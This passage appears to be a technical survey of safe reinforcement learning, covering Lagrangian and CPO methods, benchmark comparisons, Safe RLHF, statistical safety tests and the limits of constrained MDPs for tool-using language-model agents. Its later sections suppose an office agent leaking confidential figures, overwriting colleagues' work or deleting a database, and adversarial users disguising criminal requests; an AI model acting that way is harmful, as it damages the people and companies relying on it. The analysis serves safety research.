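The usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods cover only the average over the policies produced in training. Lu and colleagues point out that relying on such a guarantee means storing all of those policies and deploying one at random, and that this one may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners instead deploy the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

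Smaller steps don't necessarily make the updates converge. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) illustrate this in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* with a simple problem in which two variables each respond to the other's current value. Every update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2\sigma^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the strength of the coupling between the variables. With $\alpha\sigma = 0.1$, the distance grows by 0.5% per update, but after 1,000 updates it is 145 times its initial value.

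Lu and colleagues address this with the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation. In the warehouse, this breaks the tie at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.4375 and makes the fair coin toss the single best policy. They prove that the last policy converges for tabular and log-linear policies. The number of gradient evaluations needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^6$, which is $10^{12}$ for an error of 0.01 with constants set to one. With neural networks, where the proof no longer applies, the method performed about as well as established baselines.

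### The CPO bound

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every policy within budget during training. Each update looks for the highest reward among policies that meet the budget and stay close to the current policy $\pi_k$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \tau, \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta$$

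The agent has no data from the new policy yet, so it estimates the new policy's cost from states that the old one visited. Because the two policies are close, the error is limited. If the estimated cost is within budget, the true discounted cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le \tau + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\epsilon_c$ is the largest change in expected future cost, across all states, from using the new policy to choose the next action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_c = 0.1$, the bound allows the cost to exceed its limit by up to 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound is useless at these settings.

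CPO as implemented doesn't satisfy even this bound's assumptions. It replaces reward and cost with approximations that are linear in the network's weights, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It estimates all of them from a limited number of episodes, without the pessimistic margin that OptPess-LP adds. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Safety-Gymnasium* that these approximations sometimes produce inappropriate updates. The bound also assumes that some nearby policy meets the cost limit. If none does, CPO takes a recovery step that only reduces cost.

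In early experiments, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, who introduced Safety Gym in 2019, found that Lagrangian versions of standard algorithms kept to their cost limits more reliably than CPO, a more complex method.

### Seven methods on CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger comparison. The benchmark runs its simulations on graphics processors and has eight robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. The team trained seven safe RL methods and ordinary PPO for 500 million steps on each, with ten random seeds and a cost budget of 25. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policies' average cost was below 25, and it won if it had the highest reward among the safe methods.

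| Method | How it handles cost | Safe, out of 24 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the multiplier with a controller that damps swings | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Shows the agent its remaining budget | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while the agent is over budget | 17 | 8 |
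| FOCOPS | Limits each update, as CPO does, with a simpler calculation | 20 | 6 |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 14 | 3 |

No method was best on both reward and cost. PPOLag was the most reliable at staying within the cost limit, exceeding it only once, with a cost of 25.3, but it often gave up a lot of reward. On the middle level of Point Goal, in which a robot has to reach targets among hazards, PPOLag earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of only 7.3, while FOCOPS earned 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

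The safety count treats small and large failures alike. P3O exceeded the limit seven times, always with a cost between 25.2 and 29.0, whereas PPOSauté had a final cost of 480.5 on the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, which limits a walking robot's speed. A few successes are also weak evidence that an algorithm controls cost. PPO does not take cost into account, but it stayed within the limit on two tasks because fast policies there happened to be within budget.

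The ranking by reward also depends on tuning. On Point Push, lowering one setting that limits the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O from between 25 and 34 to more than 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. Their costs stayed close to the budget throughout.

Learning from camera images was much harder. Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO and three safe methods on the easiest level, and on five of the eight tasks none of them learned a useful policy. On the other three, the safe methods earned less reward than with direct sensor readings and stayed within the budget less reliably. The team describes safe learning from pixels as largely unsolved.

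### Over budget on the way to a safe policy

Final scores don't show what happened during training, so Tomilin and colleagues also measured violations over the whole run for PPOLag, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. Their measure averages only the amounts over budget and divides by the budget, so an agent that alternated between costs of 0 and 50 would score 0.5.

On the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity, all four methods finished training within the cost limit, but all except FOCOPS exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS stayed within the limit mainly because it barely learned the task, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPOLag. On two of the navigation tasks, all four methods had noticeable violations, because an agent with no prior knowledge has to run into hazards to learn that they incur a cost.

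PPOPID violated the budget less than PPOLag in every case where either violated it, so damping the swings in the multiplier helps. But damping can't prevent violations that happen before the agent has learned what is dangerous. SOOPER avoided these early violations in its experiments by starting from a safe baseline.

### Violations that come in clusters

A limit on expected cost also doesn't control how the cost is spread across episodes. A policy with a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and no cost in the others averages 25 per episode, the same as a policy with a cost of 25 every time.

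Costs can cluster within an episode too. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, compare two paths past a forbidden zone with similar total costs. One stays inside the zone for eight consecutive steps, while the other crosses its edge several times but never stays inside for more than three. Eckel et al. argue that the long stay is more harmful and also teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

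Their alternative measure takes the longest run of costly steps in each episode as a share of the episode's length. It keeps the highest share in each batch of episodes and averages these maximums over training. In a 50-step episode, the two paths would score 0.16 and 0.06. This measure can mislead too, because a fatal collision may last only one step and so score low.

### When the limit is zero

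Some hazards call for a cost limit of zero, which Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) study in *SB-TRPO*. This limit is a basic problem for Lagrangian methods because costs are never negative. No policy can have positive slack, so Slater's condition fails. The agent can never be under budget, so the multiplier can only rise. If the multiplier starts low, the agent may stay unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, the agent stays overcautious.

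A different problem with CPO is that its recovery steps can teach a robot to avoid a reward before it has learned to reach it safely. Suppose a corridor ends in a junction where one turn leads to the reward and the other causes a collision. An untrained robot sometimes takes the wrong turn. The fastest way to reduce collisions is to avoid the corridor, so the robot learns to stay out.

SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest cost reduction possible among nearby policies, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. If the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost among nearby policies is 6, then with $\beta = 0.75$ the update must bring the cost down to at most 7. Wagner and colleagues prove that, with exact updates on finite problems, this converges to the lowest possible cost and, for $\beta$ below 1, to the highest reward among the policies with that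 cost. The practical version uses approximations like CPO's, so the proof doesn't cover it.

They compared it with ten other methods on Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, and gave each of those ten a cost limit of zero. The table shows results for four methods on two tasks, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Car Circle, reward | Car Circle, episodes without cost | Point Goal, reward | Point Goal, episodes without cost |
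|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 2.4 | 68% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.5 | 86% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8.7 | 86% | 2.8 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 13 | 81% | 0.11 | 79% |

SB-TRPO offers a better compromise than the other algorithms, but 32% of its episodes on Point Goal still contained a violation. Its average cost there was 18, within the usual budget of 25, but the episodes with violations must have averaged about 56, since the rest had no cost. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding further safeguards at deployment.

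### The same price in language models

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, uses a Lagrange multiplier to enforce its limit on a learned cost model's average score. The KL penalty helps the optimisation in one respect. For any price $\lambda$ there is now a single best policy:

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This removes ties like the robot's, but the policy and the Lagrange multiplier can still keep changing in response to each other. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible responses, in which the constraint allows the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives that response exactly 30% of the time, which is optimal, but ordinary Lagrangian training failed to settle there.

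Their remedy is an "optimistic" update, meaning one that predicts the next gradient, not one that is optimistic about unknown actions. In the version for language models, the multiplier's update uses twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the violation has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2, the update uses 0.1 instead of 0.2, so the multiplier rises more slowly and stops rising before the policy overshoots.

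Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the optimum if training can adjust the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum. The neighbourhood's size depends on the training error and on $p_{\min}$, the lowest probability the policy gives any response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, $p_{\min}$ can be at most $10^{-500}$, so the result is very weak support for convergence in a real model.

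They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They deliberately used step sizes large enough to destabilise ordinary Lagrangian training. The optimistic version met the constraint and scored better on both reward and safety. But the scores came from the same kind of learned models that guided the training, so the result shows better control of the cost model's score and does not show that people would judge fewer responses harmful. High-confidence RLHF adds a statistical test of the finished model, but that test also depends on how cost is measured.

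### Prices inside GRPO

GRPO complicates the method because it divides each group's scores by their standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the algorithm combines reward and cost before normalising, changing one multiplier also changes the standard deviation, and therefore the influence of the reward and every other constraint.

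Girgis and colleagues' version normalises reward and cost separately and then combines them. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct and one breaks a rule. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the costs 0.24, so with equal weights the cost has about half the reward's influence in a combined score. After separate normalisation, the two have equal influence. Girgis and colleagues report that their version keeps to the constraints better in a gridworld, a driving benchmark and a mathematics task, without a loss of performance. They acknowledge that the update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly, so the duality theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

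Their cost is 1 if a response or a drive breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, so the cost limit is a maximum violation rate. A group without violations provides no information about the constraint. At a violation rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no violations.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies this approach to robots that act on camera images and written instructions. To avoid real collisions during reinforcement learning, the robot's policy trains inside a video model that predicts the result of each action. A separate network predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at every step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest predicted probabilities, and the limit is 0.2.

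| Work | What it measures as cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tomilin and colleagues | Simulated hazards and rule violations, summed over an episode | Average of 25 |
| Wagner and colleagues | Simulated hazards and rule violations | Zero |
| Li and colleagues | Score from Safe RLHF's learned cost model | Average of zero |
| Girgis and colleagues | Whether a run breaks a rule | Chosen violation rate |
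| *SafeDojo* | Highest predicted contact probabilities in imagined runs | Average of 0.2 |

The trained policy's predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget. In the test simulator, it completed 64.5% of tasks at the level it had trained on, but only 53.25% without a collision, so about one success in six involved a collision. The strongest competing method completed 45% of tasks without a collision. The paper states that meeting the predicted limit doesn't establish safety in deployment.

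The initial value of the multiplier also mattered more than the theory suggests it should. On one task, the rate of collision-free success was 58% with an initial multiplier of 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier could fall by at most 0.01 per update, so a multiplier that started too high could stay too high for much of the run.

The contact predictor separates dangerous steps from safe ones well, with an AUROC of 91% to 97% on held-out data. But AUROC measures only how well the predictor ranks steps. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUROC unchanged, yet a policy with a cost of 0.4 would then appear to meet its cost limit exactly.

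## Can a safety guarantee come from testing the finished policy?

Penalty methods can't guarantee that the final policy stays within its cost limit. After training, though, a developer can freeze the policy, measure its cost on fresh episodes, and use elementary statistics to turn that measurement into a guarantee. This works even for a network with billions of parameters, as long as the test episodes are independent and resemble the ones the policy will encounter in use.

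### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

Suppose a frozen policy $\pi$ runs for $m$ independent test episodes, and the cost of each lies between $a$ and $b$. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true expected cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi) \le \bar c + (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\bar c$ is the average cost in the test. With costs between 0 and 1, 10,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.012. If the policy averages 0.030 in the test, we can be 95% confident that its true expected cost is below 0.042.

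The formula doesn't depend on the number of states, features or parameters, because each episode, however complicated, produces a single number, and the inequality concerns only the average of those numbers. OptPess-LP relies on the same inequality but needs a bound that covers every policy, whereas a test has to bound the cost of only one.

In the warehouse, a run can include up to 20 collisions, so $b-a$ is 20. If a policy averages 0.1 collisions in the test, about 3,750 runs are enough to show that it is within the budget of 0.5. OptPess-LP would need at least 460 billion baseline runs before it tried any other policy, but it keeps the robot safe while it learns. The test requires someone to run an unproven policy thousands of times, which can cause collisions on a real warehouse floor but does no harm if the policy is a language model and nobody acts on its answers.

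The developer must also choose the policy before looking at the test data. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates on the same 10,000 episodes is still acceptable, since dividing $\delta$ by 1,000 only raises the margin to 0.022. But training chooses from far more candidates. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and a bound covering all of them would have a margin of about 745 on a cost that can't exceed 1. The small margin is therefore valid only if the test data played no part in training.

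### Rare failures need millions of trials

When each trial either fails or succeeds, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding's inequality. The probability that a policy with failure rate $p$ has no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$. After 10,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

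Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million. A language model can generate three million responses, but someone or something has to check them. At one minute per response, one person would need about 25 working years. A rate of one in a million also isn't low for a widely used system, which would fail about 100 times a day if it gave 100 million responses a day.

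### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, make this kind of statistical guarantee part of the learning algorithm. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

$$\Pr\left(g(\text{alg}(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta$$

Here $D$ is the data, $\text{alg}(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour and is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$. The designer has to ensure in advance that the algorithm satisfies the constraint, so the user doesn't have to find a suitable penalty by trial and error.

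In one example, the algorithm predicted university grades from entrance exams, using records of 43,303 students. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the difference between the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points, with a probability of about 95%.

Another example used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The Seldonian algorithm had records from an existing insulin policy and could return a new policy only if it was confident that the new one would not make dangerously low blood sugar more common. An ordinary algorithm often returned policies that did make it more common, even though the reward penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It could improve the treatment with three to six months of data, and otherwise left it unchanged. By the $3/n$ rule, 200 trials without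 a failure show that its failure rate is below about 1.5%.

An algorithm that never changes the treatment also satisfies the constraint, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful. Thomas and colleagues also point out that their scheme doesn't prevent harms that the user never considered.

### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains separate reward and cost models, as Safe RLHF does, and splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.

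On the training set, the language model maximises reward under a pessimistic version of the cost limit $\tau$:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C] + K(\delta)\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C] \le \tau$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]$ and $\hat{\mathbb{S}}[C]$ are the average and standard deviation of the responses' cost scores. Safe RLHF has no $K$ term. Chittepu and colleagues add it because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, which makes the chosen version look safer than it is. With batches of 128 responses and 4,000 test prompts, their formula gives a $K$ of about 0.5, so the average cost has to be half a standard deviation below the limit.

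The finished model then answers the test prompts, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on its expected cost. With 4,000 prompts and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is only 0.02 standard deviations above the measured average, so a model that met the training constraint is likely to pass. If the bound is within the limit, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the base model.

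HC-RLHF returns an unsafe model only if the model's expected cost is over the limit while the upper bound on that cost is within it, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The proof doesn't depend on how the model was trained. The t-test assumes that the average score is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation with thousands of prompts.

$\delta$ bounds the probability that an unsafe model passes, not the probability that a model which passed is unsafe. Suppose a training method always produces models slightly over the limit. With $\delta = 0.1$, up to 100 of 1,000 such models could pass, and all 100 would be unsafe. Retrying after a failed test also makes it more likely that an unsafe model eventually passes. If ten unsafe models are each tested on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%.

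### Results on three models

Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three small language models. GPT-4o-mini judged the responses to 100 prompts.

| Model | Responses the cost model rated safe | More helpful than Safe RLHF / less helpful | More harmless than Safe RLHF / less harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 99% | 55% / 30% | 46% / 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 57% / 29% | 49% / 33% |
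| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | Similar trend, no figures | Similar trend, no figures |

With only 100 prompts, the differences in harmlessness are about as large as chance could plausibly produce. The first column also shows that a limit on average cost allows some individual responses to exceed it. Even by the cost model's own scores, 1% to 3% of responses did.

To check the guarantee, the team ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$, and it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty trials can show only that the failure rate is below about 10%, which the theorem already guarantees. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

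In another experiment, the team tried five cost limits from 0 down to −12 with Llama3.2-3B. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The pessimistic constraint may therefore help training as well as testing, although the team ran each setting only once.

The cost model is a bigger problem than the sample size. Chittepu and colleagues trained it only on comparisons, leaving out the training terms that make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well but could turn a pass into a failure, so a limit of zero doesn't correspond to a fixed level of harm. Testing on more prompts would measure the average score more precisely but wouldn't correct this. A developer could instead have people label a random sample of test responses as harmful or harmless and apply the same bounds to the labels. This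 would remove the cost model from the test, but not the labellers' mistakes.

### Adjusting an unsafe policy

A Seldonian test can only accept or reject a policy. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, instead move an untested policy towards a safe one until the estimated risk is acceptable. Their method needs a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose expected loss is within the user's tolerance $\alpha$, and records of what happened when that policy acted. It limits how much more often the new policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ may take an action:

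$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a|x) \propto \min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a|x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a|x)\right)$$

A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy, and a large one gives the new policy. Importance sampling on the records estimates the risk at each $\beta$ without any new runs, because the agent can compute the probability of each recorded action under both policies.

Suppose the safe policy chooses actions A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the new policy with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Only C causes harm, and the agent has to learn this from 1,000 recorded actions.

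| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 22% | 67% | 11% | 12.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 62.3% |

The estimates are slightly higher than the true risks because the method assumes that the next action, whose outcome is unknown, will have the worst possible loss. The search goes upwards from the safest $\beta$ and stops at the first estimate over the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, it accepts a $\beta$ of 4 and rejects 5. Testing every $\beta$ and picking the most aggressive one that looked safe would favour values whose risk the data happened to understate.

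The agent draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability $\min(1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_{\text{new}})$. At $\beta = 4$, it always accepts A and B but accepts C only 6.7% of the time, so it needs 2.3 draws on average. This rejection sampling is applied to a finished model, so a developer can change the tolerance without retraining.

Limiting the ratio also gives some protection against harms that the records don't contain. At $\beta = 4$ in this example, no action can become more than about nine times as likely as under the safe policy. If the safe policy does something disastrous one time in a million, the adjusted policy does it at most about nine times in a million. Testing an arbitrary new policy on held-out data doesn't provide such a limit.

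Prinster and colleagues' theorem bounds the expected loss by

$$\alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ measures how much the chosen $\beta$ changes, in relative terms, when one recorded sample replaces another. With a tolerance of 10%, a maximum loss of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The theorem also assumes exact weights. These take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

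The guarantee is weaker than HC-RLHF's in one way, because it averages over possible calibration datasets. If half of them led to a policy with 5% risk and half to one with 15% risk, the average would still be 10%.

### Medical answers and molecule design

The medical experiment uses a related method that filters individual claims without using likelihood ratios. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from a collection of medical datasets, and GPT-4o split each answer into separate claims. The method removes claims whose confidence is below a threshold intended to keep the share of false claims among the rest within a chosen limit.

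Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the share of false claims. If an answer has four true claims and one false one, 20% are false, but if a higher threshold removes three of the true claims, 50% are false. Earlier methods needed a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter, or used a more cautious substitute. Prinster and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and lower it until the estimated share gets too high.

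Over 25 random splits of the data, the share of false claims stayed at or below every target from 0.5% to 10%. The method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false, by comparing them with reference answers that were partly written by language models. The results therefore show that the method limits the share of claims labeled false in this way, which may differ from the share that are medically wrong.

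The molecule experiment does use the likelihood-ratio method, on synthetic functions that imitate the design of biological molecules. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and some combinations of symbols were infeasible. Without the method, the share of infeasible sequences rose above 80% over repeated rounds of DPO training. The method let the team control this share through $\alpha$.

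Moderate control, with $\alpha$ above 0.6, even led to slightly better designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a tolerance of 60% is reasonable only when a failure wastes just one test. The sequences were also short. Likelihood ratios multiply across tokens, as they do across the steps of a long episode, so a strict limit on the ratio may keep the adjusted policy very close to the safe one when responses are long.

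### Confidence bounds on two settings

Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also avoid bounding anything inside the network. Their method, PLS, first uses recorded data to train a policy to produce episodes that match two extra inputs, a target for total reward and a target for total cost. In practice, the policy often misses these targets. With a cost target of 20, it may incur 30, or act so conservatively that it incurs only 5.

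PLS therefore treats the two targets as settings to adjust during deployment. One Gaussian process estimates the policy's expected total cost as a function of the two targets, and another estimates its expected total reward, so the problem has two parameters instead of millions. The confidence bounds apply to these totals, not to the network's weights or the cost of individual states.

The agent starts with targets already known to be safe. It then tries a new target only if the upper bound on its cost is within the budget, first to find more safe targets and later to raise the reward. With 1,000 candidate pairs and a 5% failure probability, the bounds at the hundredth trial are 6.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The bounds depend on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, as in a test of several policies.

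The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent deploys is within the budget. Unlike a plain test, it needs assumptions about how cost varies between untried targets. Wachi and colleagues show that a Gaussian process is a good approximation under conditions that include a large dataset and a nearly deterministic environment. The theorem also uses a known limit on how fast cost changes between targets. In the experiments they set this limit to zero, which would be correct only if cost were the same for every target.

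PLS was the only one of seven methods whose final policies kept average cost within the budget on all nine simulated robot tasks, for budgets of both 20 and 40. It also earned the highest reward among the safe methods on most tasks. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few deployments before the final policy may be unsafe, because an accurate Gaussian process isn't always available. They also note that even with the best targets, the policy may not be the best possible, because PLS never retrains the network.

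### When users or cases differ from the test

All these guarantees assume that conditions stay the same after the test. Suppose one test prompt in 1,000 is a disguised request for help with a crime, and the model complies with half of them, so 0.05% of its responses are harmful. If word spreads that the disguise works and such requests grow to 5% of prompts, the rate rises to 2.5%, although the model hasn't changed. Chittepu and colleagues name adversarial users as one reason their guarantee could weaken. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such changes and recalibrating, but a monitor can detect a change only after some of the new prompts have arrived.

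Even if nothing changes after testing, a good average can hide a high risk for some people. A medical assistant could make errors in 1% of its answers about common conditions and 41% of its answers about rare ones. If rare conditions account for a tenth of the questions, the overall error rate is 5%. Patients with rare conditions would need a separate bound, and a test of 10,000 random questions includes only about 1,000 about those conditions. If there are 100 rare conditions, each gets about ten questions on average, and even ten correct answers would show only that the error rate for that condition is below about 26%.

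## Which assumptions fail for agents built on language models?

An agent that acts inside a company is harder to test and to describe as a CMDP than a model that only answers questions.

Suppose a company gives a language model access to its shared folders and email. An employee asks it to update the price list and notify the suppliers, and the model does this through tool calls, which are structured commands that other software executes. Each request is an episode of at most 30 tool calls. The state is all the text so far, including tool outputs, and an action is one tool call with its arguments. The reward is 1 if the employee accepts the result. The cost is 1 for each incident, such as destroying a colleague's work or sending a confidential figure to an outsider, and the budget is 0.01 incidents per request.

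*Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tool-using agents in much the same way, with a growing text as the state. It notes that the action space is unbounded because the tool arguments are free text. The tabular proofs assume a finite action space, so they do not apply to these agents, and most of their other assumptions are doubtful too.

### A state that includes what matters

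In a CMDP, the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. The text in the agent's context leaves out too much to serve as that state. Suppose the agent reads a price list at step 3, a colleague edits it at step 10, and the agent saves its own version at step 12. The save overwrites the colleague's edit, but the agent's context would be identical if the colleague had not edited the list.

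This is easy to fix for files. The software can compare version numbers before each save and alert the agent to any change, which adds the missing fact to the state. But designers have to know which hidden facts matter, and it is much harder to list everything that determines whether a message will do harm.

A hard limit on each episode also requires the agent to track how much of the limit it has used. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) adds the remaining tool calls and output tokens to the state and updates them after every step. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a remaining budget for safety costs in the same way.

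### A cost that someone observes

Recent work on cost limits for tool-using agents mostly restricts tool calls, tokens and money, which can be counted exactly. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) comes closer to a safety cost. It models customer service as a CMDP with a limit on total cost, where the cost can represent limited resources or breaches of company policy. However, it attaches the cost to the agent's underlying decision, such as what to offer a customer, and not to the wording of the reply, so a misleading sentence would add no cost by itself.

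Real harms often go undetected when they happen. Suppose the office agent leaks something in 2% of requests, but only one leak in five is ever detected. The recorded rate approaches 0.4%, well below the 1% budget, so OptPess-LP would certify an agent that leaks at twice the permitted rate.

The company can partly correct this by having people review a random sample of requests in full. In 1,000 requests, they should find about 20 leaks, compared with the four that would have come to light without the review. Reviewers will still miss harms they don't recognise.

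### Resets and a stable environment

The proofs that use a safe baseline assume that the environment resets before every episode. Snapshots make this nearly true for files, since the company can restore last night's folder. Restoring a snapshot may not undo the effects of a sent message, because the recipient may already have acted on it. Holding messages in a queue for ten minutes helps only with mistakes that somebody notices in that time.

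The theory also assumes that the environment stays the same between episodes. But companies reorganise, replace software and give agents new permissions, and colleagues check an agent's work less as they come to trust it. The simplest fix is to discard data from before a major change. If that leaves 500 requests out of 10,000, the margin in Hoeffding's inequality for a cost between 0 and 1 grows from 0.012 to 0.055, more than five times the budget. When a newer language model replaces the old one, records of how the company's systems respond remain valid, but tests of the old policy provide little evidence about the new one.

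### A safe policy to start from

Refusing every request is an obvious candidate for the office agent's safe baseline. If refusing never causes an incident, its slack is the whole budget. Refusing earns no reward and provides no data on editing or sending, but the agent can mix it with riskier actions. If attempting an unfamiliar request causes at most one incident, the agent can attempt one request in 100, refuse the rest, and stay within the budget of 0.01. But refusing can also cause harm, since failing to forward a safety warning can be worse than forwarding a badly worded one.

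A better baseline is to have an employee approve every edit and message, but this takes a lot of time. A company that can't supply a whole safe policy may still have written procedures. *MENTOR* (2026) enforces such procedures on an agent's tool calls. A language model turns the request and any free-text tool output into structured events, and ordinary code then checks each proposed call against the procedures. The system either returns its verdict and advice to the agent as text or changes token probabilities while the agent writes the call. The procedures can include duties, so an agent can't comply just by doing nothing. The system refuses the agent's attempt to finish while a duty is open, up to a preset number of calls.

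The code applies its rules exactly, but it depends on the labeler. Suppose a rule forbids sending prices outside the company before the finance department approves them. If the labeler overlooks a price in the middle of a paragraph, the check lets the message through. The text version also depends on the agent following the advice, and *MENTOR* found that small models can have difficulty doing so.

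### Averages and disasters

The last assumption is that expected cost is the right measure of harm, although it ignores how costs are spread across episodes. The expected cost per request is 0.01 both for an agent that sends a trivial message to the wrong person once in 100 requests, at a cost of 1, and for an agent that deletes the customer database once in a million requests, at a cost of 10,000.

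*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this standard problem and takes its name from an inequality that also uses the variance. For a total cost $C$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\Pr(C \ge \mu + t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}$$

The bound on the probability of a cost of 5 or more is 0.04% for the first agent and 80% for the second. The 80% is far too high as an estimate, but setting a limit on this bound would at least rule out the agent that deletes databases.

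The variance is hard to measure. In 10,000 test requests, there is a 99% chance that the second agent never deletes the database, in which case its measured variance is zero. A different risk measure can't make up for a lack of data about rare disasters. Limiting the largest possible loss is more effective, for example by not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

### When one action can be fatal

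A guarantee like OptCMDP's allows total violation to grow like $\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ episodes, so the total can reach about 1,000 after a million episodes. That may be tolerable when each violation is a dented parcel, but a company may not survive losing all its data even once.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell in advance which is which. An optimistic agent has to try one and may be stuck with low reward forever. A pessimistic agent has no better grounds for choosing, since the worst case is the same for both actions.

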